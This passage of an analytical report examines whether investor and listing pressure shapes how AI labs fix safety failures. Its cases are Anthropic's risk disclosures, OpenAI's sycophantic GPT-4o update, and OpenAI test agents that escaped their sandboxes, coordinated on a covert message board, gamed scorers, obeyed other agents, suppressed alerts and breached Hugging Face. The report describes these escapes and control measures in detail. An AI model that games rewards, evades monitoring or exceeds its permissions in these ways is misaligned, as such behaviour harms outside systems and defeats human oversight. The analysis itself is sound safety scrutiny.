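A company that lists in the United States must tell investors what could go wrong. Mills found that Anthropic used 69,800 words to do this, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and disclosed that its models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. Four models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to become an administrator, changed system settings and accessed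 someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

In the passage Mills quotes on the conflict between growth and safety, Anthropic tells investors that its success depends in large part on having the best models, but warns that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The warning covers development in general, but it also applies to repairs, because a root-cause fix takes time to develop and test. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic calls capability and safety "mutually reinforcing" elsewhere in the same filing. Both could be true, since safe models may sell better in the long run even if a particular fix reduces sales in the short term.

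Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such a decline would make it harder to know $p$ and $p'$ in the earlier formula, the chances that a failure returns after each kind of fix. A lab could then pay for a deep repair without being able to show that it was any better than the patch.

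Companies write these sections largely to limit their liability. Buyers can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, and a company that warned them is easier to defend. An extra warning does little harm, so lawyers include almost everything. A company can also get into trouble for calling something a possibility when it has already happened, which may help explain why Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. The warnings are good evidence that Anthropic foresaw a conflict between growth and safety, but not of what it did when it faced one.

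Commentators disagree about how candid the warnings are. The State of AI, a news site, points out that talking about catastrophe had carried little risk for Anthropic and even helped its brand, whereas a prospectus carries legal risk. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it wouldn't slow development unless the rest of the industry did too. Less than two weeks after listing, it announced a delay to its next model anyway, so the prospectus was a poor guide to what the company would do.

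A prospectus also covers only the share of the harm that reaches the company, which the earlier formula called $s$. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. Investors could read the whole filing and still have no financial reason to ask for a fix that mostly benefits other people.

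### Whether a listing adds pressure or relieves it

In the case Mills sets out, a listing adds pressure because shareholders will want Anthropic to build better models than its competitors, and its safety commitments may get in the way. Expectations are very high. Mowshowitz called Anthropic's 45% revenue growth in the third quarter "not good growth". The company's valuation in prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news, which is more than $40 billion for a company worth over a trillion dollars. Mowshowitz thinks the fall would have been larger if people hadn't already known about the weak quarter.

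Even so, most fixes would have too small an effect to notice in such figures. A loss of $2 million a week comes to $26 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. But if a fix took products that bring in a tenth of revenue off sale for six weeks, the company would lose about $775 million in revenue, and quarterly growth would fall from 45% to 38%. Investors would notice that, so pressure from a listing should matter mostly for the largest fixes, such as withdrawing a leading model.

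Investors may not punish restraint much. They paid more than the planned price for Anthropic's stock, even though the founders kept control and a trust chooses most of the board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic had also withheld its Mythos model from general release in April, when the company was worth about $380 billion. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought the decision could benefit Anthropic in the long run. By late May, investors valued the company at more than twice the April figure. Revenue growth probably explains most of that rise, but withholding Mythos hadn't scared investors away.

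The opposing view is that a listing relieves the pressure because it brings in money that a lab can spend on slow repairs. In Anthropic's case, it also left the founders in control. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, suggests that this arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns. That protection depends on the founders' judgment, and it doesn't reduce what Anthropic owes for computing power. In *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the Irish Times predicts that the company will burn billions in its first years on the market and ask investors for patience. Mowshowitz is more optimistic about its finances and points to positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

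The months before the listing offer some evidence of how a lab behaves while courting investors. In September, Anthropic said its new models would interrupt users less often, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. At about the same time, OpenAI warned customers that its safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted the two companies and noted that OpenAI was at an earlier stage of its own listing.

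This could reflect a lab putting customers' convenience first as it nears a sale of shares, or a more accurate filter, which would also interrupt people less. The percentages don't show whether more dangerous requests got through. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require the rate of missed misuse before and after the change.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes that investors test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Anthropic had been public for less than three weeks by early December, so it hadn't yet faced such a test as a listed company.

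More disclosure could help outsiders judge how AI labs handle safety problems. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* argues that public investors will force AI companies to confront problems that private funding rounds could overlook. A listed company has to publish its results every quarter and update its warnings to investors, so a costly delay will be easier to see. However, the rules don't require it to list its safety failures or explain how it fixed each one, so shareholders may not be able to tell from its filings whether it retrained a model or edited its prompt.

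## ChatGPT's flattering update and the growth targets that followed

In March 2025, the month OpenAI agreed to its $40 billion raise, Sam Altman and other company leaders began receiving odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into the messages. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the emails as one of the first signs that something was wrong.

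ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. An update from late March 2025, which staff called GG, and one from April, which they called HH, both flattered users. OpenAI withdrew HH within days and went back to GG.

### How OpenAI chose HH

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT that year, oversaw the April update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing what they did. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

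In its post-mortem, OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal, together with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

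Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone, but such changes can still encourage flattery when combined. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan, and the main reward signal scores an honest answer 0.20 points above a flattering one. Two changes to the training each add 0.12 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.08 points higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 points higher, and training starts to make flattery more likely. Only a test of the combined model would catch this, and OpenAI's tests before launch didn't include one for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

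The problem may also be older than the thumbs-up signal. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that user feedback had significantly increased ChatGPT's daily use. One person who worked on the model called it "a 'wow' bump". A blog post of the same title by ziyunli quotes the story's explanation of the method. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Early versions trained heavily this way didn't improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the method in later updates because users liked the result, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. On this account, removing one reward signal in April wouldn't have removed the cause.

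HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder, saying that some testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. This is hard to reconcile with the employees' account, unless the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a correct diagnosis of the problem, not just a vague unease.

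Both accounts agree on why OpenAI released HH. A few experts disliked the update, but it had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the company chose to launch it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with people trying to misuse the model, so a chatbot that flattered ordinary users could pass them.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

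OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when Altman announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and edited the system prompt late on Sunday. Fortune reported that the old prompt had told the model to "match the user's vibe", according to a hacker who got ChatGPT to reveal it. On Monday, as the rollback began, teams gathered in a hastily arranged war room to find out what had gone wrong. By Tuesday afternoon, Altman said, all free users had the earlier version back and paying users would probably get it later that day, Fortune reported.

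OpenAI used the prompt edit to limit the harm while it prepared something better. Willison called the edit a temporary fix after reading the post-mortem. The rollback also went against the A/B test OpenAI had relied on a few days earlier, which had shown that users were more likely to return to HH. A company that cared only about return rates might have kept HH. However, OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update and were mocking it in public, so keeping it would have hurt the company too.

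### Why OpenAI went back only as far as March

The rollback restored GG, the update from late March. After the HH episode, Altman complained on X that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", a complaint that also covered GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't roll back further because GG had improved ChatGPT's maths, science and coding.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI calls the restored model "an earlier version of GPT‑4o with more balanced responses". That is probably true compared with HH, but OpenAI doesn't mention that the earlier version had a milder form of the same fault, or that the company could have restored an older one. A reader would reasonably conclude that the rollback had solved the problem.

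Withdrawing HH could have prevented only a small part of the harm to ChatGPT users, because HH was available for about five days and GPT-4o then stayed the default for about another hundred. Some of the worst cases also began before HH existed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for tying a noose. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

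So the rollback was a narrow fix. It removed the version that had embarrassed the company and left a less extreme one in place. Doing more would have given customers who used ChatGPT for coding or homework a worse product. OpenAI may also have underestimated the danger, since at the time it wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The Times gives the technical gains as the reason for keeping GG and doesn't report that anyone mentioned investors.

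### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction and to refine its training methods. That would address the root cause, but long-term satisfaction isn't the same as wellbeing. For example, someone who depends on a chatbot for company may be satisfied with it for months.

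The post-mortem a few days later went further and promised changes to how OpenAI approves releases:

- Problems such as deception, made-up facts and bad personality traits would now be able to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good.
- OpenAI would test for sycophancy before each release.
- Staff's own impressions would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers, who could give direct feedback.
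- The company would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

These promises address the failure well. The first might have stopped HH if it had been in force in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no case in which OpenAI held back a popular update because its testers objected, which would be the best evidence that the first promise worked.

OpenAI also wrote that it hadn't seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as much a year earlier. But some of its staff had seen the danger years before. In 2020 the company supplied the language model behind Replika, an app whose users created chatbot companions and often fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times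 that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### The MIT study and GPT-5

OpenAI began studying users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before the April update. In May 2024 it demonstrated a voice mode that sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Outside testers said "thank you" to it more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" at the end. That autumn, OpenAI safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month.

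The voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Still, the finding should have worried a company that tracked how often people came back, although that measure isn't identical to how much they used ChatGPT. Someone who asks for one recipe a day and someone who talks to ChatGPT for eight hours both count as daily users.

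The slower repair came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. According to the Times, GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI said another update in October made the model better at recognising distress and calming conversations. The company also began to suggest breaks during long sessions, search for discussions of suicide, and alert parents whose children said they planned to hurt themselves.

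Outside researchers found that GPT-5 responded better to mental health problems. In October, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab worked on the comparison, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the person's symptoms rather than only suggesting a hotline. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated mental health crises.

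Vasan said GPT-5 couldn't pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, and the MIT lab found that it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These weaknesses affect the heaviest users, who had fared worst in the earlier study. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company had since made meaningful improvements.

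After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team examined a sample of conversations. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. Both rates are from after the release, so on their own they don't show how much GPT-5 helped. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

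GPT-5 is evidence against a strong version of the claim that pressure from large capital raises shapes how labs fix safety problems. OpenAI was the world's most heavily funded AI startup, yet within about three and a half months of the April failure it made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default for everyone. Not all users welcomed the change.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August, without warning its users. Many complained that GPT-5 was colder. One wrote in a popular Reddit post that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". On Sunday Altman said GPT-4o would return, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, and admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake. OpenAI restored it for paying users only.

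Restoring GPT-4o partly undid the fix. Subscription revenue was an obvious reason to restore it, but there were others. Some people used the model for work and had lost it overnight. Platformer argued that labs should give users several months to adjust before removing a model, unless it could cause a catastrophe. An abrupt withdrawal could also hurt the people most attached to GPT-4o. But a company that thought the model was dangerous to some customers could have restored it with an end date, or kept it away from people who showed signs of distress. Altman instead promised in October to keep it available to paying adults.

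OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. When OpenAI (2026) announced the decision two weeks earlier, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed. It didn't mention safety as a reason. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models.

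If the Journal is right, OpenAI had a safety reason to withdraw the model but waited until hardly anyone used it, when withdrawing it cost little. That fits the idea that labs put off expensive fixes, though the officials may have reached their view only late in 2025. The retirement was also incomplete, because developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that people were using that access to recreate their companions at home.

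### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits followed in California in November. Four of the people in those seven cases had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". They are referring to the original launch in May 2024, a year before HH.

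A San Francisco judge agreed on 3 February 2026 to coordinate 12 of the California cases, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases discussed in the lawyers' motion were wrongful-death claims. In August another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported, and the cases were still pending.

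A separate case is going ahead in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and his estate says ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the suit until the state cases are decided because they might not resolve it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

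States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more state attorneys general on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite the flattery as evidence that the company worked to increase engagement and make users dependent.

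These are all allegations, and a court could find OpenAI negligent without learning why. The suits may still matter a great deal for the question about capital, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Board papers or messages to investors from April 2025 would be far better evidence than anything now public. The suits also raise the share of the harm that OpenAI has to pay for ($s$ in the earlier formula), which gives it more reason to fix root causes.

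### Code Orange and code red

GPT-5's colder manner seems to have slowed OpenAI's growth. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack described the message to the Times. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

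According to public figures, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in late April 2025, 700 million in early August and 910 million in early 2026. That is roughly 10% growth a month before GPT-5 and 4% to 5% a month afterwards. The Information reports that OpenAI had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that the slowdown began with GPT-5, when users complained that the model seemed cold and that its abilities had improved less than they expected.

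Competition from Google is another possible explanation. Its Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by October, helped by an image generator released in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August too, so the user counts alone can't separate the effect of GPT-5's colder tone from that of a stronger competitor.

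By mid-October Altman had announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could choose its personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 then made the default model warmer. A chatbot can be warm and still refuse to confirm a delusion, so these changes didn't necessarily reverse the safety gains. But the Stanford comparison took place in October, before the warmer updates, so it can't show whether the gains lasted.

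Altman warned staff again on 1 December, writing in a "code red" memo that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". Google had released Gemini 3, its latest model, two weeks earlier. ChatGPT's website visits had fallen to 5.84 billion in November, while Gemini's had risen 14% in a month to 1.35 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Altman told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation.

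The memo also told them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues note that these signals include the one-click ratings that had helped make GPT-4o so flattering. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits. This could be sensible, since a lab with a sycophancy test that can block a launch can use ratings more safely than a lab without one. But OpenAI was also relying on its new checks to hold back a pressure it was deliberately increasing, and the race with Google gave it a strong reason to pass its own tests.

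### The evidence about investors

OpenAI considered user behaviour when it launched HH, and this is the best-documented point in the case. The company admits that positive A/B test results decided the launch, and four employees say those results showed users returning daily at a higher rate. The Times also reports that the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure by April 2025.

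Investor pressure is a much less certain explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI is under "enormous pressure to justify its sky-high valuation" and to raise billions more. This is the reporters' own assessment, and it is plausible, but none of the employees they quote connects that pressure to HH or to the choice of GG. The raise agreed in March could have made managers more anxious about growth in April. However, Turley had introduced detailed usage tracking in early 2023, two years before that raise, when some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. OpenAI later hired many people from large technology companies that try to keep users on their apps. Both facts suggest that the metrics came partly from common practice at consumer software companies.

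In both alarms, OpenAI reportedly blamed competitors in its messages to staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman even postponed OpenAI's advertising plans in the code red memo, which meant giving up revenue for the time being. Investors could still have had influence, because shareholders in a fast-growing company may care more about its number of users than about this year's advertising sales. The pressure to raise money is therefore hard to separate from the pressure to beat Google.

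A closer link appears early in 2026. According to The Information, OpenAI's leaders told investors that ChatGPT's growth had picked up again, and they credited the warmer personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and the models' better performance on workplace tasks. They also said they expected 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. But OpenAI had made the model warmer before that conversation, and there is no sign that investors had asked for the change.

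OpenAI denies that it chases use for its own sake. Wong told the Times that the company's aim is "healthy engagement" and that it tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Most people who return probably do find it useful, but somebody who can't stop talking to a chatbot also returns every day, and a return rate doesn't distinguish between the two. OpenAI could support its reply by publishing how often its newer models agree with delusions or discourage users from seeing friends, alongside the growth figures it already gives investors.

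## OpenAI's response to warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had filed to list its shares a month earlier. The first warnings began more than six weeks before the breach and reached only OpenAI's own staff, whereas users had complained right away about ChatGPT's flattering update.

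Most of what outsiders know about the weeks before the breach comes from a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on the same day in August. Both are the company's own accounts of its mistakes, published while several states were already asking questions.

### Warnings from May to July

The models ran as agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and meant most of them to work alone. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for a file its task required. Agents that found such notes added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way onto the internet.

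According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board at about that time, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or explain what it did next. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI knew in late May. The team did know then, but the people who later had to respond apparently did not.

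On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. They also saw that agents were using the shared service to post messages to each other and to get around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and OpenAI does not say why. The scanning may have looked normal for a hacking test, but these agents had strayed well beyond their assigned targets. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before.

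Heavy use by the agents took the service offline late on 4 July. The next day staff opened a security incident and found the administrator-level break-in. Over 5 and 6 July they shut down the compromised service, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and launched a rebuilt version. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. By the end of that day they had a new message board.

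The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this a favourite detail.

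### Why the July repair was a narrow fix

On 5 July, the responders thought the security of one shared service had failed, and they repaired it. The repair was reasonable for that problem, but it didn't address whatever had made the agents break in. The agents still faced tasks they couldn't solve, and they had still learned in training that tampering with the systems around them could benefit them. OpenAI wiped the message board only as a side effect of rebuilding the service.

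The model that led the July break-in had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Wiping the board didn't remove what the model had learned then, and its agents soon found another way to leave notes. Stone described the same pattern in ordinary software. The chance of a recurrence after the narrow fix ($p$ in the earlier formula) turned out to be close to 1.

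OpenAI maintains that the leaders in charge of the 5 July response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered that agents were communicating. This matters for judging motive, because people who mistake a problem for an ordinary security flaw aren't knowingly choosing an easy fix over a more thorough one.

However, the staff who responded on 27 June, eight days before the repair, had themselves found agents using a message board, and OpenAI doesn't explain how that information failed to reach their leaders. The company's two accounts also differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. OpenAI wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have". Security analysts at IANS, a research firm, viewed this as mainly a failure of incident response, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem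 Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes gaps in both monitoring and governance.

### The causes OpenAI named

After the breach, OpenAI searched records of millions of training and test runs for similar behaviour. It found that the model had learned to cheat partly because cheating had earned rewards. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the stored original, copied it and received a high reward, which made such behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

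Many of the agents also had no good way to finish, a problem OpenAI's account covers under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

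Much of the agents' cheating, including their attack on Hugging Face, did nothing for their scores. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the result. Most agents already had the right answer, according to OpenAI, but they had read online that the scorer would check how they got it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

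OpenAI traces the message board to separate training that teaches some agents to cooperate through an official tool. It believes the habit spread to situations where agents had no such tool and were supposed to work alone. Agents also took orders from strangers. One held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission, then ran it when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others identified the activity as hacking and refused to take part.

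These causes all concern the model or its training, but OpenAI also ran the tests without safeguards that its customers get. Its products include a system prompt instructing models to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. After the incident, it built a test of how often models break into systems outside their task, and found that the system prompt and surrounding software from its products could cut the rate more than 100-fold.

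A system prompt is a shallow fix, but OpenAI's experiments suggest that one might have prevented much of the harm. The experiments were preliminary, though, and OpenAI designed them after it knew what to look for. Greenblatt counts about 1,200 agents on the message board. If a prompt had reduced misbehavior among them by a similar amount, about a dozen would still have misbehaved, and a single agent that found a working method could have posted it for the others. The prompt would probably have made the breach less likely without removing its cause.

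OpenAI also had a better tool available, AI monitors that read the reasoning models write out before they act. It was already using them in many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but hadn't extended them to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

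### What OpenAI changed after the breach

The response after 20 July went much deeper than the one two weeks earlier.

| What contributed to the breach | Repair of 5 and 6 July, as OpenAI describes it | Response after 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the shared service | Blocked the known route, removed exposed credentials | Removed the service from the sandboxes and tightened isolation |
| Training that rewarded cheating | None | More scorers that judge how a model did the task |
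| Tasks with no safe way to stop | None | Rewards for reporting a broken task, asking for help or stopping |
| Agents obeying strangers | Wiped the message board as a side effect | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| No monitoring of reasoning in these tests | None | Compulsory monitoring for the most capable models |
| Warnings that didn't reach leaders | None | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run |

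Several entries in the last column were still in progress in August. OpenAI noted that many of the alignment methods had been in development well before the incident, so the root-cause fix took less effort to start than it appears.

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the break-in. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that uses rewards, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

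Staff must now pause an activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule would have required staff to justify continuing the test on 27 June, when it kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it, if the alert had counted as severe enough. It is unclear whether it would have.

The changes to rewards come closest to fixing the root cause, because an agent that earns a reward for reporting a broken task no longer needs to cheat to score well. But OpenAI is also adding reward signals that discourage detected bad behaviour, and these could teach a model to hide such behaviour, the risk Hochberg described. Agents in this incident had already tried to erase or alter records to fool the automated scorer. However, OpenAI found little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers, and the agents described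 their deceptions openly in their reasoning.

It is hard to say whether these changes have worked, because OpenAI hasn't published the rate of such incidents before and after them. California's lawyers point to a worrying report from OpenAI in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). OpenAI may have found this because it was looking harder, but the finding also means that monitoring alone isn't enough.

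### Whether the planned listing explains the July repair

The timing of the shallow repair fits the claim about capital. The rest of the evidence fits less well.

The model that led the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. A longer halt to its tests wouldn't have lost OpenAI any sales of that model, so $m$, the weekly revenue lost to delay in the earlier formula, was close to zero. This rules out the most direct way a share sale could have pushed OpenAI towards a patch instead of a longer halt, because the halt wouldn't have caused a drop in revenue for investors to notice.

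But the tests were connected to OpenAI's business. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was in the same round of testing and played a smaller part in the breach. Another model in the tests came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's upcoming model. Stopping every cybersecurity test for a month might have delayed a product, and a company preparing to go public would care about that. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone considered a possible delay on 27 June or 5 July.

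OpenAI's listing was pending both when it made the shallow repair in early July and when it paused training a few weeks later. Altman didn't put off the listing until September, so the listing alone can't explain why the two responses were so different. Between the two responses, OpenAI learned what its agents had done, and the public found out too.

The pause is real but limited evidence against the claim. OpenAI accepted delays to models it meant to sell while it was preparing to go public, but it was also under heavy scrutiny. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a coalition of states wrote a letter earlier in August, before OpenAI announced that it would slow model development, and that Alabama then opened an investigation. The listing may even have encouraged the deeper response, since investors would not have welcomed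 a second breach.

Commercial pressure could still have weakened OpenAI's safety practices earlier, even if nobody chose a narrow fix. Monitoring every test takes computing power that a lab could use to train models, and OpenAI said after the breach that it was investing "significantly more compute resources" in monitoring. A company in a hurry might also leave research systems with weaker safeguards than its products, or restart tests before working out why they went wrong. Commercial pressure would then be an indirect cause of the poor escalation that OpenAI describes. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns the company's general pace, and competition with Google and Anthropic would produce the same pace without any sale of shares.

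### California's lawsuit

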